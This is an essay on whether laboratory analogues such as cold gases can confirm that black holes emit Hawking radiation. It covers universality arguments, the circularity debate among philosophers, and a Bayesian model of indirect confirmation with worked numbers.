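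Like Unruh's formula for condensates, the result is accurate only if the horizon is much larger than the length at which *f* starts to matter. Black holes meet this requirement far better than any laboratory system. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, the horizon is about 10<sup>38</sup> times larger than that length.

The dispersion relation is only one way to represent unknown physics, so Unruh and Schützhold also looked for more general conditions. They assumed that waves turn into particles only near the horizon and proposed three conditions that together guarantee Hawking's result.

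**Free fall.** If physics at the shortest lengths has a preferred state of motion, it must be free fall into the black hole. In a fluid, falling freely corresponds to drifting with the flow, and staying at rest relative to the black hole corresponds to staying at rest relative to the channel walls. Sound is the motion of atoms that drift with the flow, so a fluid can easily meet this condition. But if short waves are also subject to friction against something at rest relative to the walls, waves of negative frequency grow and those of positive frequency die away, much as wind blowing over water raises waves. This upsets the ratio that makes the spectrum thermal. Nobody knows whether space has anything like atoms at the Planck length or, if it does, how they move near a black hole.

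The short waves must start in their ground state, the state with the least energy quantum theory allows. In a condensate, experimenters can cool the gas and measure how close they have come to this state. In a black hole, if short waves travel faster than light, they come from the interior and ultimately from the singularity, where current theory fails, and there is no obvious reason for them to start in their ground state. The starting state could greatly change what the black hole emits. For particles of the same class as electrons, at a frequency where 2πω/κ is 3, the average number emitted is 0.05 if the waves start in their ground state and 0.95 if they start fully excited. With a particular mixture of the two states, the black hole would emit nothing.

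**Slow change.** Conditions must change slowly compared with the short waves' own vibrations, so that waves in their lowest state stay there. This sounds safe, since one would expect such short waves to vibrate extremely fast. But they might not. In the counterexample, frequency follows the rule

$$\omega^2=\sin^2k+m^2$$

in Planck units, where *m* is small. When *k* equals π the sine is zero, so a wave of about the Planck length vibrates as slowly as a very long one. Gentle changes far from the black hole could then excite it before it arrived. Atoms in a regular crystal lattice do allow slow vibrations at some short wavelengths, so the idea is not far-fetched.

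Unruh and Schützhold say that their counterexamples "do not appear to be unphysical or artificial", and conclude that it is an open question whether real black holes radiate. Like Hawking's, their calculation treats spacetime as fixed. *Stability properties of Hawking radiation in the presence of ultraviolet violation* (2014), a thesis that uses the same kind of dispersion relation, calls it an open question whether that approximation is valid at such high frequencies.

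Philosophers disagree about how to use this result. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* treats it as an argument that the Hawking effect is robust and universal. Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, object that it supports Hawking's prediction only if there is independent evidence that black holes meet the three conditions. The objection seems right, because the calculation establishes that any system meeting the conditions will radiate, and experiments can establish that a condensate meets them, but neither shows whether a black hole does.

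### Three arguments compared with Wilson's

Unruh and Schützhold's is not the only argument that the details do not matter. Gryb and colleagues compare three families of such arguments with Wilson's. (Thébault, one of the three, is also among the main defenders of learning about black holes from analogue experiments.)

One family of arguments relies on Einstein's equivalence principle, according to which gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. An accelerating detector in empty space should register thermal radiation, so a detector held still near a horizon should too. The accelerating detector would still register this radiation if physics changed at short lengths in a way that respects relativity, but not under some changes that violate relativity. Another problem is that the argument concerns a detector near the horizon rather than a distant one. Waves that are longer than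 the Planck length for an observer near the horizon make up only a negligible share of what a distant detector would eventually receive.

Another family of derivations uses the symmetries of the horizon. Very close to the horizon, the equations for a field simplify to those for a field in one dimension of space. Quantum theory breaks one of the symmetries of the simplified equations, and the particles needed to compensate have the spectrum Hawking predicted. Because this result depends only on broad features of the horizon, it should hold in many theories of quantum gravity. But the derivations assume that the horizon stays sharp and fixed even for the shortest waves, and they leave out the collapse that formed the black hole and its evaporation.

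The third family consists of arguments from dispersion relations, like Unruh and Schützhold's. The table summarises how the arguments compare.

| Argument | Range of small-scale theories | Range of systems | Fit to realistic systems | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's, for critical points | Wide | Wide | Good | Strong |
| Equivalence principle | Narrow | Moderate | Poor | None |
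| Horizon symmetries | Fairly wide | Narrow | Poor | None |
| Dispersion relations | Narrow for black holes | Wide | Good | Some, from analogues |

Gryb and colleagues think the arguments about black holes do worse because they lack "integration". In Wilson's argument, unknown details and differences between materials drop out for the same reason, so evidence for one is evidence for the other. In the arguments from dispersion relations, evidence for one need not be evidence for the other. A smooth correction such as *f*(*k*) suits fluids, condensates and glass fibres, which is why the argument applies to so many systems. But quantum gravity might have effects that no such correction can describe. In some theories, the number of dimensions changes at short lengths, or space is not smooth enough for a wavelength to mean anything.

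When physicists detect the effect in another fluid, they learn that it holds for one more material whose small-scale physics meets the argument's assumptions, but they do not widen the range of quantum-gravity theories to which the argument applies.

Gryb and colleagues suggest combining the argument from dispersion relations with the one from horizon symmetries, since each is strong where the other is weak, but nobody has yet done so. The argument from dispersion relations follows Hawking's derivation, which depends on the horizon having formed at some time, while the argument from symmetries treats the horizon as if it had always existed.

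### When such an argument is relevant

Perhaps no universality argument about black holes, however ingenious, would be convincing. *Putting theory in its place* (Field 2021) distinguishes the strength of a universality argument from its relevance. An argument is strong if its conclusion follows from its premises, and relevant if it bears on the systems in question. Field holds that we should expect an argument to be significantly relevant to a domain only if we know enough about the structure of that domain's small-scale physics or can test its large-scale behaviour.

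Critical points meet both requirements because physicists knew that the forces between atoms in these materials have a short range, as Wilson's argument requires, and had measured the exponents. Guggenheim's curve came about 25 years before Wilson's explanation. If the exponents of neon and manganese fluoride had been different, physicists would have concluded that the two did not belong in the same class. For Hawking radiation, physicists do not know the small-scale physics of a black hole and cannot measure what it emits.

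Unruh and Schützhold's conditions make "enough" more definite. Their argument would be relevant if we had good evidence about whether short waves near a horizon fall freely, start in their ground state and vibrate quickly, even without a complete theory of quantum gravity.

Nappo and Cangiotti think that requiring access to the target is too strict. Astronomers routinely use the properties of stars they have observed to predict those of more distant stars they have not. But Field's requirements allow for this, because astronomers know what stars consist of and so meet the first requirement even where they don't meet the second.

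Nappo and Cangiotti base their own account of the experiments' value on Mary Hesse's work on analogy in the 1960s. On this account, a laboratory system can teach us about a target if the two share physical similarities and not just equations, those similarities are relevant to the effect, and no known or expected difference undermines the comparison. A fluid is a useful stand-in for a black hole because its wave equation also fails at very short wavelengths. If the radiation still appears in the fluid, the corresponding difficulty for black holes may be less serious than it looked.

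This reasonably describes why Unruh's idea interested physicists. But it does not avoid the problem with universality, because each of Unruh and Schützhold's counterexamples describes a difference that would undermine the comparison. Physicists do not know that black holes differ from fluids in these ways, but they have little evidence against this. Field's doctoral thesis, *Building Black Holes* (2023), reaches the compatible conclusion that analogue experiments can significantly confirm claims about their targets, but only with the help of an independently plausible claim that is relevant to both systems.

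### Atoms that stand in for other materials

Physicists are in a much better position when they can test the target under some conditions, even if not under all. Evans and Thébault, with the physicist Dominik Hangleiter, discuss such a case in *How to engineer a quantum wavefunction*.

Their source system is a gas of ultracold rubidium atoms in a lattice made of laser light, which holds the atoms in place like eggs in a tray. The atoms obey the Bose–Hubbard model, in which the energy is

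$$H=-J\sum_{\langle j,k\rangle}b_j^\dagger b_k+U\sum_j b_j^\dagger b_j^\dagger b_j b_j+\sum_j\mu_j\,b_j^\dagger b_j$$

Here *b*<sub>*k*</sub> stands for removing an atom from site *k*, and *b*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>†</sup> for adding one at site *j*. *J* is the energy gained when atoms hop between neighbouring sites, *U* is the energy needed to put two atoms on the same site, and μ<sub>*j*</sub> is the energy of site *j*. If *J* dominates, the atoms spread over the whole lattice and form a superfluid. If *U* dominates, they stay where they are, and the gas becomes an insulator. In 2002 physicists saw a gas change from one to the other as they adjusted the lasers.

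Three very different materials undergo a transition of the same kind.

| System | What hops | What controls the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Cold atoms in a laser lattice | Rubidium atoms | Lasers and a magnetic field |
| Helium in porous glass | Helium atoms | Density of the helium |
| Dimer magnet | Excited pairs of spins | Magnetic field |
| Josephson junction array | Pairs of electrons | Coupling and capacitance of the islands |

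Evans, Hangleiter and Thébault call systems the same material type if they have the same composition at the relevant scale. Diamond and graphite are both carbon but have different structures, so whether they count as the same type depends on the scale. Systems are the same empirical type if equivalent experiments on them, within some range of conditions, give similar results. Rubidium and an array of superconductors are different material types but can be the same empirical type. Grouping systems by empirical type is close to the view that systems are the same kind if they obey the same equations. In an example from *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, air, water, smoke and liquid helium may all be the same kind of system for someone studying whirlpools.

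A Josephson junction array, for example, consists of small superconducting islands separated by thin barriers. Pairs of electrons hop from island to island. Physicists cool arrays with different ratios of coupling to charging energy and measure how the electrical resistance changes. They can then find the ratio at which the array changes from a superconductor to an insulator, and compare it with the Bose–Hubbard model's prediction. Stray charges and energy losses make such measurements very difficult outside a narrow range of conditions. Physicists who want to understand quantum effects outside this range, such as the behaviour of magnetic vortices, can study the corresponding vortices in cold atoms.

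The inference from the atoms to the array has three premises: quantum theory applies to the array throughout the range of interest, experiments have shown that the Bose–Hubbard model describes the array in part of that range, and there are theoretical reasons to think the model also holds in the rest. Evans, Hangleiter and Thébault say that without the experiments on the array itself, our basic theory of the array might be completely wrong, and the inference would be much weaker.

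Even with those experiments, the inference can fail because the cold atoms lack the stray charges and losses that make the array hard to measure. An experiment on the atoms may therefore reveal how a perfect Bose–Hubbard system behaves and still mislead physicists about an actual array. Hangleiter, Carolan and Thébault (2021), in *Analogue Quantum Simulation*, distinguish learning about a mathematical model from learning about a concrete physical system. The atoms are excellent for learning about the model, but to learn about an array, physicists also need to know how far it departs from the model, and they can find that out only by studying arrays. Evans, Hangleiter and Thébault accept that such inferences are generally weaker than those from direct experiments.

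### The early universe in a cold gas

Condensates can also imitate an expanding universe. According to quantum theory, expansion can create particles out of empty space if it is fast compared with the vibrations of the waves. If a wave in its lowest state suddenly changes frequency from ω<sub>1</sub> to ω<sub>2</sub>, the average number of particles created is

$$N=\frac{(\omega_1-\omega_2)^2}{4\,\omega_1\omega_2}$$

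In a condensate, experimenters can produce such a change by weakening the forces between the atoms, which slows sound. Sound then takes longer to cross the gas, just as light takes longer to cross a universe that has grown. If the speed of sound halves suddenly, each long wave ends up with an average of one eighth of a phonon, but hardly any phonons appear if it halves very gradually.

In 2022 a group in Heidelberg did this with a flat condensate of potassium atoms and detected the phonons from the patterns they made in the density. An earlier experiment rapidly expanded a ring of atoms, which stretched the sound waves in it as cosmic expansion stretches light. Theorists are still working on other cases. *Efimovian Phonon Production for an Analog Coasting Universe in Bose-Einstein Condensates* (2026) covers a universe that expands at a constant rate, and *Analog Cosmology in a Quenched Bose-Einstein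 Condensate Bubble* (2026) covers a bubble of condensate after a sudden change.

Nobody can experiment on the early universe, but it left traces that can be observed. Most cosmologists think that it went through inflation, a very brief period of extremely fast expansion, and that quantum fluctuations during inflation grew into galaxies. The background radiation varies in temperature across the sky by about one part in 100,000, and the variations are nearly equally strong at different sizes, as the simplest theories of inflation predict. Cosmologists can therefore compare the theory with data from the early universe itself, which nobody can do for Hawking radiation.

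The theory of particle creation has not been well tested in the early universe, though. Observations have ruled out many versions of inflation, and Tajik and colleagues think that Alexei Starobinsky's, the first, may be the only one to have survived. But they describe inflation as an application of a fundamental theory that physicists do not yet have. Physicists can observe only one universe, and a pattern in its oldest light that fits the theory does not prove that quantum fluctuations produced the pattern.

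Evidence for one effect of the expansion does not automatically support others. Parra López (2024), in *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory*, investigates whether expansion could have created dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity, and how to study the process in condensates. Experimenters have to start and stop the expansion artificially, and Parra López calculates that when the start and stop are already quick, making them quicker hardly changes the number of phonons. This helps in interpreting the experiments, but neither this result nor the pattern in the background radiation shows whether dark matter came from expansion.

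### What access contributes

The three targets differ in what physicists can find out about them without the laboratory model.

| Target | Small-scale physics | Evidence about the effect in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Other Bose–Hubbard materials | Largely known | Direct measurements in some conditions |
| The early universe | Unknown at the shortest lengths | Indirect traces in the background radiation |
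| Black holes | Unknown at the shortest lengths | None |

Gravitational waves from black hole mergers agree with general relativity, which supports the part of Hawking's calculation that describes spacetime on large scales. The doubtful part concerns what happens at the Planck length. The waves are many kilometres long and carry no information about that scale that physicists can currently use.

The table also ranks the cases by how much the laboratory models can teach us, which supports part of the view that access matters. Rubidium is a good guide to a superconducting array mostly because of what physicists have learned from superconducting arrays. Evans and Thébault are right that scientists can have good reason to believe in a phenomenon without detecting it in the target, since the vortices in an array may be as hard to observe as anything in astronomy. But where the inference is convincing,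 scientists have either detected something closely related or learned what the target is like on a small scale.

That knowledge can come from systems other than the target. The dispersion relation in Unruh and Schützhold's third counterexample, in which very short waves travel slowly, could also have created extra particles during inflation, and they point out that this might have changed the pattern in the background radiation. If cosmologists found such a change, or could show that there was none, they would learn something about the shortest waves that might also apply near black holes. This would provide evidence about one of the three conditions and make the experiments with cold gases more informative than they are now.

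## Does the argument from laboratory black holes assume its conclusion?

Physicists disagree about whether the experiments with cold gases bear on black holes. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* quotes Jeff Steinhauer, who refers to "experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction", and Daniel Harlow, who thinks such experiments "won't teach us anything about black holes". Philosophers have debated this since 2014, and much of their debate is about whether the case for the experiments is circular.

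Whether black holes radiate also matters for research on quantum gravity. In the early 1970s Jacob Bekenstein noticed that the laws of black holes resemble the laws of heat, with the area of the horizon corresponding to entropy. Physicists at first treated this as a curiosity, because a black hole that absorbs everything and emits nothing has a temperature of zero. The radiation Hawking predicted would give it a temperature above zero. Many physicists now use the resemblance as a guide to quantum gravity, and they would lose that guide if black holes turned out not to radiate.

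### Five steps from a gas to a black hole

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2014), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that experiments on laboratory models could confirm that black holes radiate. Their paper appeared in a journal in 2017, and *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* quotes its central argument in full. Applied to a cold gas, the argument goes like this:

1. The modelling framework that physicists use for the gas describes it well enough, within some range of conditions.
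2. The modelling framework that physicists use for black holes describes them well enough, within some range of conditions. This framework has a quantum field in a fixed, curved spacetime with a horizon, and the range covers only times after the black hole has formed.
3. The two frameworks have the same mathematical form throughout these ranges.
4. Physicists want to know how black holes behave in their range of conditions but cannot observe it.
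5. Physicists can put the gas into the matching conditions and establish that it emits pairs of phonons.

The conclusion is that black holes emit Hawking radiation.

Two systems can obey equations of the same form and have little else in common, so Dardashti and colleagues add two kinds of support for the inference from one to the other. Universality arguments, such as Unruh and Schützhold's, are supposed to show that the differences between atoms and whatever exists at the Planck length do not matter to the effect. Experiments on several materials then test whether the effect depends on what a system is made of. Dardashti and colleagues think this support makes the inference much stronger than an ordinary argument by analogy, which philosophers usually treat as a reason to investigate a hypothesis rather than to believe it.

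### The step about black holes

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich object that the argument begs the question. Hawking derived the radiation from the framework in step 2. If that framework describes black holes accurately enough for his derivation to work, then black holes radiate, and the experiment with the gas is not needed to show it. If physicists doubt that the framework is that accurate, they cannot use it as a premise.

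Step 1 has no such problem, because physicists have tested the theory of condensates on systems just like the gas. Evidence for step 2 is much weaker. Astronomers have confirmed that light follows the curved paths predicted by general relativity, as the framework implies, but many other theories would imply the same. If inflation happened, the framework also explains the pattern in the background radiation, which is a more specific success. But string gas cosmology, a rival to inflation, makes the same predictions for everything cosmologists can currently measure, and derives them from the thermodynamics of a gas of strings, without using quantum fields in curved spacetime.

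Unruh and Schützhold's argument does not fill the gap. It assumes that physics at the shortest lengths has a preferred state of motion, which conflicts with relativity. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich point out that physicists have looked for such conflicts in ordinary experiments, and that the results make the assumption unlikely except under strict conditions. They accept that a different universality argument could replace it.

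They also consider a more modest reading of the 2017 argument, on which the experiments show that small-scale details do not matter in the gas and so, by analogy, in a black hole. On this reading we would learn that physicists can ignore those details when they describe any radiation from black holes, but not that black holes radiate.

The objection rests on a distinction between two claims:

- **Claim A.** Anything that our current theory of black holes describes accurately will radiate.
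- **Claim B.** Actual black holes radiate.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich hold that analogue experiments can confirm only claim A. To infer claim B from claim A, we also need to know that the theory describes actual black holes accurately.

This does not quite show that the experiments are irrelevant to claim B. Suppose, for simplicity, that black holes radiate if and only if claim A is true and the theory describes them accurately. Suppose also that these conditions are independent, with probabilities of 60% and 50%. The probability of claim B is then 30%. An experiment that raised the probability of claim A to 90% would raise that of claim B to 45%, even if it provided no evidence about whether the theory fits black holes.

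But a gas probably could not support claim A this strongly. If "accurately" covers even the shortest waves, claim A follows from Hawking's mathematics and needs no experiment. If it covers only long waves, claim A is a generalisation about systems with every possible kind of small-scale physics, and experimenters have tested only systems made of ordinary matter.

### What the reply answers

Evans and Thébault find it hard to tell what kind of circularity the critics mean, so they answer several versions of the charge.

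Taken literally, the charge is that the argument is premise-circular. Evans and Thébault reply that no inductive argument can be, because its conclusion always goes beyond its premises. This is true by definition, but it does not fix the five steps as written. If step 2 means that the framework is accurate enough for Hawking's derivation, the conclusion follows from step 2 alone, and the experiment on the gas adds no support. The argument needs a weaker step 2, perhaps that the framework is probably right about black holes, except that nobody knows whether the shortest waves make it inaccurate. The experiments could then help to reduce that doubt.

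The critics also make the weaker objection that even the probabilistic version of the argument presupposes some chance that black holes behave as the framework implies. Evans and Thébault answer that all inductive reasoning presupposes some chance that its hypothesis is true. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. For example, someone who has seen a white raven is certain that not all ravens are black, and no number of black ravens will change that. The weaker objection fails because giving a hypothesis a 1% chance is not the same as assuming it is true.

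Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich make a better point with an example about consciousness. A functionalist gives a probability of 0.75 to the thesis that anything organised in the right way is conscious, whatever it is made of. A dualist gives it 0.01. Both then observe thousands of people. The critics say that each observation would raise the probability a little, until both had to believe that the population of China, suitably organised, is conscious as a whole. The dualist would rightly complain that observing individual people has nothing to do with the question.

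Bayes' rule supports the dualist here. Both philosophers expect people to be conscious whether or not the thesis is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probabilities stay at 0.75 and 0.01. The evidence fails because it is irrelevant, not because the reasoning is circular. The same objection applies to the cold gas. The standard theory of condensates predicts the phonons regardless of what black holes do, so a physicist who is certain of that theory learns nothing about black holes by detecting them. Evans and Thébault partly accept this, since they say we learn more about the target from materials whose basic physics we are less certain about.

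Evans and Thébault think the most promising version of the objection is that the argument is rule-circular. To apply the laboratory results to black holes, physicists have to reason from one kind of system to another, but the reliability of such reasoning is the point in dispute. Evans and Thébault answer with inductive triangulation, in which physicists find an effect in one material, predict it in a second and then look for it there. A record of successes would be a good reply to someone who doubts all reasoning between different materials but trusts other kinds of induction.

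The record of laboratory successes is less impressive as evidence about black holes, because physicists choose which materials to test. Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026) point out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that it makes sense to test only laboratory systems that fit the framework. Most of the successes will therefore come from materials in which physicists already had good reason to expect the effect, whereas nobody selected black holes in this way.

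Perhaps the critics' real worry is that nobody can reach a black hole. Evans and Thébault reply that this objection would also rule out much of astrophysics, including what we know about gamma rays in the cores of stars. Black holes are also partly accessible. By the early 2000s, astronomers had tracked stars near the centre of the Milky Way closely enough to leave almost no doubt that they orbit a supermassive black hole. Evans and Thébault conclude that stars and black holes differ in accessibility only by degree.

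Experiments can confirm claims about an inaccessible target, as they have for stars, but the argument from laboratory black holes is weaker. Physicists have used accelerators to study the nuclear reactions that occur in stars, with the same kinds of nuclei. For black holes, they can observe the orbits of nearby stars, but these carry no information about waves near the Planck length.

A critic might also suspect that the universality arguments are too similar to Hawking's derivation to support it. Evans and Thébault acknowledge that Unruh and Schützhold treat spacetime as fixed and count particles the same way Hawking did. But they point out that the later calculation is specifically about what happens when Hawking's approximation fails. This difference is real, but an error in treating spacetime as fixed would affect both calculations.

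These replies do not remove the objection that the support is possible but very weak, and Evans and Thébault concede most of it. They accept that there are reasonable grounds for doubting the current universality arguments. If those arguments deserve little confidence, they say, no number of experiments could strongly support the claim that black holes radiate. Even with much better arguments and many successful experiments, the claim would not be beyond reasonable doubt. They still insist that the support is not zero.

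Part of the dispute arose from a typographical error in a preprint. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich quoted the preprint, in which Thébault described analogue experiments as a possible source of "conclusive" support. Evans and Thébault explained that the word should have been "substantial", as it is in the published version. Linnemann and Wüthrich still cited the preprint in 2026 and called its claim strange.

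### Hesse's material analogies

Nappo and Cangiotti accept much of the criticism of the 2017 argument. They think its appeal to a variety of experiments amounts to little more than counting instances, which is especially weak evidence when we already know that the next case differs from the earlier ones. Biologists who generalise from a few species can rely on common ancestry, whereas nothing comparable connects gases with black holes. But Nappo and Cangiotti think Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich go too far in concluding that the experiments cannot confirm anything about black holes.

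They give two examples to show that the objection would rule out good science. In 1610 Galileo inferred that the Moon has mountains, because wavy lines on its surface resembled the shadows that mountains cast over valleys on Earth. His inference depended on light travelling in straight lines on the Moon, which nobody had confirmed. If scientists could never rely on an unconfirmed theory about the system they are studying, Galileo's observations would not have been evidence for mountains.

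That rule would be too strict, but Galileo was in a better position than physicists who study Hawking radiation. Nobody had a specific reason to think that light behaves differently on the Moon, whereas physicists expect Hawking's approximation to fail at very short wavelengths. Galileo could also watch the shadows on the Moon change as the Sun rose over it.

In their other example, astronomers predict the properties of distant stars from those of nearer ones. This is a good reason not to require access to every target, but it supports the step from a gas to a black hole less well, because the astronomers reason from stars to other stars.

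Nappo and Cangiotti's own account relies on Hesse's distinction between formal and material analogies. In a formal analogy, two systems share a structure but are otherwise unrelated, as when the mathematics of quantum mechanics is applied to financial transactions. A material analogy, such as the one between mice and people, can support predictions. Hesse sets three conditions for a material analogy: scientists can recognise the similarities without relying on the theory in question (materiality), the similarities are relevant to the predicted effect, and there is no known or expected critical difference between the systems.

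Dardashti and colleagues had argued that the first condition fails because a black hole and a fluid share no physical property. Nappo and Cangiotti reply that Hesse did not require a shared property. She allowed for machines built to imitate something made of a different material, as long as the parts are related in the same way. In a 1972 seminar, Unruh illustrated a black hole with a fish screaming in a waterfall, and physicists can see the resemblance without knowing Hawking's calculation. Both systems have a stable surface from which waves cannot escape and a maximum speed for those waves, and in both the physics of very short lengths might interfere. The matching equations do not count because they are only a formal similarity.

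To show that the experiments are relevant to black holes, Nappo and Cangiotti return to the trans-Planckian problem. Fluids have a counterpart to this problem because Unruh's derivation ignores atoms. If an experiment finds the radiation anyway, ignoring atoms did not undermine the prediction. Hawking's derivation does not specify a mechanism that produces the radiation, and waves travel in similar ways near both kinds of horizon. Nappo and Cangiotti therefore consider it a serious possibility that Hawking's approximation does not undermine his prediction for black holes either.

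They add an argument about amplifiers, which Unruh published in 2011. An amplifier that multiplies the strength of a wave by *A* must also mix in a second wave with strength *B*, because quantum theory requires that

$$A^2-B^2=1$$

Even with no input, the amplifier emits an average of *B*² quanta of noise. If it makes waves 10% stronger, *A* is 1.1 and *B*² is 0.21. Unruh showed that this noise is thermal, with a temperature that depends only on the frequency and the amplification. In Hawking's model a horizon amplifies waves, so Nappo and Cangiotti expect the result to apply to black holes too.

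But this result doesn't establish the doubtful part of Hawking's prediction, which is that the radiation has a single temperature. An amplifier with the same 10% gain at every frequency emits 0.21 quanta at every frequency, which corresponds to twice the temperature at twice the frequency. To give a single temperature, the amplification has to fall with frequency in one particular way. Whether it does so near a black hole depends on how the shortest waves behave, so the trans-Planckian problem remains.

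Hesse's third condition is the hardest to judge. In a fluid, short waves travel at a different speed from long ones, so an outgoing wave cannot have been infinitely short near the horizon. Nobody knows what prevents this in a black hole. Nappo and Cangiotti answer that theorists have found the radiation for various strengths of this effect of wavelength on speed, and for speculative mechanisms that do not involve it. They acknowledge that the results become ambiguous when the effect is very weak, for reasons nobody fully understands. They also quote Unruh, who wrote that something could make black holes behave differently from every laboratory model but that it is "hard to imagine what that something could be".

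This condition is weak because scientists can meet it through ignorance. A toxicologist who had never examined a mouse's liver would know of no critical difference between how mice and people respond to aflatoxin. Failing to find a difference is good evidence that there is none only if someone could have found one, and nobody can yet examine the shortest waves near a black hole. Unruh and Schützhold's counterexamples also show that some possible differences are not hard to imagine.

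Nappo and Cangiotti are suitably cautious. They hold that the experiments can give only limited support, because the similarities are few and nobody knows of a common cause. They think significant confirmation would require something else, such as direct observation. Their argument also concerns an ideal experiment on stimulated radiation, and they take no position on whether any actual experiment has come close enough to it.

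### Giving up inaccessibility as the dividing line

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich originally defined analogue experiments as those whose targets are inaccessible. On their view, a physicist who studies resonance in an electrical circuit to learn about pendulums is doing an ordinary experiment, because anyone can check that pendulums obey equations of the same form. Nobody can check this for black holes, so they classified the work on cold gases as analogue experiments.

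In 2026 Crowther gave up this definition because it ruled out confirmation and conflicted with the common belief that conventional experiments can aim at knowledge of inaccessible targets. Crowther now argues that analogue experiments are nothing special, and that each is either a conventional experiment or a material analogy. This concedes Evans and Thébault's general point about inaccessible targets, but Crowther maintains that inaccessibility causes particular difficulties for confirming Hawking radiation.

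Abandoning the definition makes the debate clearer. The old definition implied that an analogue experiment could not confirm anything about its target. Under the new one, philosophers have to ask how good the reasons are for thinking that a particular gas resembles a black hole. The answer doesn't depend on whether work with the gas is called a conventional experiment or a material analogy, since either can be a good or poor guide to its target.

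Linnemann and Wüthrich have developed the original complaint into a dilemma. The connection between the gas and the black hole must depend on a theory of the shortest waves. If the theory is speculative, we can't be confident in the connection. If it is well established and implies that black holes radiate, we can infer the radiation from the theory, and the experiment on the gas adds nothing.

Evidence from cosmology about one of Unruh and Schützhold's conditions could make the gas more informative without showing that black holes radiate, so these alternatives are not the only ones. But the dilemma does identify a limit, because physicists need the gas less as they learn more about the shortest waves near black holes.

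### What the parties share and where they differ

Both sides now accept that laboratory results cannot by themselves establish that black holes radiate. Evans and Thébault, Nappo and Cangiotti, and Linnemann and Wüthrich also agree that current universality arguments are not good enough for these results to strongly support that claim.

Everyone in the debate thinks the experiments have some use. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich say that they help physicists explore the modelling framework and discover features of it that would otherwise have stayed obscure. The experiments can also show how robust the effect is in laboratory systems, which are worth studying in their own right. Parra López, a physicist, argues that analogue experiments can be useful without confirming anything about their targets, and credits them with shaping the thesis's approach to how an expanding universe creates particles.

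The parties still disagree about whether the experiments confirm anything about black holes, as Linnemann and Wüthrich describe. Dardashti and colleagues claimed in 2017 that confirmation could be significant, but their later Bayesian paper seems to claim only a small increase in probability. Field accepts only a small increase, and Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich rejected both claims in their original paper. Linnemann and Wüthrich now add that an increase in probability does not count as confirmation unless scientists have good reason to trust the probabilities they started with.

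This disagreement is partly about the word "confirmation", but it also affects which experiments physicists should do next. Evans and Thébault want the effect tested in a wide range of materials, including some whose physics is less well understood, because those results would be less predictable. Nappo and Cangiotti think this is bad advice. They prefer experiments that resemble black holes more closely, and they doubt that anyone could recognise the radiation in a material without already knowing a good deal about how the material behaves.

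Physicists learn little from a result they were certain to get. But if they detected apparent Hawking radiation in a poorly understood material, they would struggle to rule out another process in the material or a fault in the apparatus.

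## How far analogue results can raise confidence

Anyone who thinks experiments on cold gases and optical fibres support Hawking's prediction still has to say how strongly. Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg, with the philosopher Stephan Hartmann, modelled this support mathematically in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*. Several other philosophers have since criticised or extended their model.

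The four use probabilities because simpler accounts of scientific testing seem to rule out such support. On those accounts, a theory gains support only when someone observes something it predicts, and the theory of black holes predicts nothing about rubidium atoms. Hartmann, Dardashti and colleagues (2017), in *Dumb Holes and Bayesian Confirmation*, point out that Bayes' rule also allows indirect support, in which the evidence and the hypothesis both depend on a third thing. For example, a wet pavement in one street makes it more likely that the next street is wet, because rain would have wet both. Someone who already knows it rained learns nothing about the second street by looking at the first.

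### Four claims and the links between them

The model contains four claims, each of which may be true or false:

- **M.** The modelling framework for black holes describes them well enough in the relevant conditions. If it does, they emit Hawking radiation.
- **A.** The modelling framework for the laboratory system describes that system well enough.
- **E.** Experimenters detect the effect in the laboratory system.
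- **X.** Physics at very short wavelengths makes no significant difference to Hawking radiation.

X plays the part of the rain. It bears on both frameworks, and the laboratory framework bears on what experimenters detect:

$$M\leftarrow X\rightarrow A\rightarrow E$$

A diagram like this, together with the probabilities for its arrows, is a Bayesian network. Without X, the network splits into two unconnected parts, so detecting the effect in a gas does not change the probability of M. Even if the equations for the gas and the black hole match perfectly, the match alone provides no support in this model.

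Other shared assumptions, such as that space has three dimensions, could also connect the two pieces. But physicists are already so sure of this one that no experiment on a gas could make them noticeably surer, so it would carry hardly any support from one piece to the other. X is more useful because physicists are unsure about it. Unruh and Schützhold's calculation supports it, but the trans-Planckian problem is a reason to doubt it.

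The model's first theorem is that E raises the probability of M if four conditions hold:

1. The probability of X is neither 0 nor 1.
2. M is more probable if X is true than if it is false.
3. A is more probable if X is true than if it is false.
4. E is more probable if A is true than if it is false.

The size of the increase is

$$P(M\mid E)-P(M)=\frac{P(X)\,P(\text{not-}X)}{P(E)}\;d_M\,d_A\,d_E$$

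where *d*<sub>M</sub> is the difference that X makes to the probability of M, *d*<sub>A</sub> is the difference that X makes to the probability of A, and *d*<sub>E</sub> is the difference that A makes to the probability of E. Because the formula multiplies these differences, a weak link anywhere in the chain makes the whole increase small, and a missing link makes it zero.

### A simplified example

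A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how the increase behaves. It leaves out A and connects X directly to the experimental results. Let X be the claim that the effect is universal, with a starting probability of 0.3. The target shows the effect with probability 0.9 if X is true and 0.3 if it is false. The starting probability that the target shows the effect is therefore

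$$0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.3=0.48$$

Each success in a new medium is twice as probable if X is true as if it is false, and the successes are independent once we know whether X is true. One success doubles the odds on X from 3 to 7 to 6 to 7, so its probability rises to 0.46. The probability that the target shows the effect rises to

$$0.46\times0.9+0.54\times0.3=0.58$$

The table continues the calculation, and repeats it for someone who thinks at the start that X has a probability of only 0.01.

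| Successes | Probability of X, starting at 0.3 | Probability of the target effect | Same, if X starts at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.480 | 0.306 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.577 | 0.312 |
| 2 | 0.632 | 0.679 | 0.323 |
| 5 | 0.932 | 0.859 | 0.447 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.899 | 0.847 |

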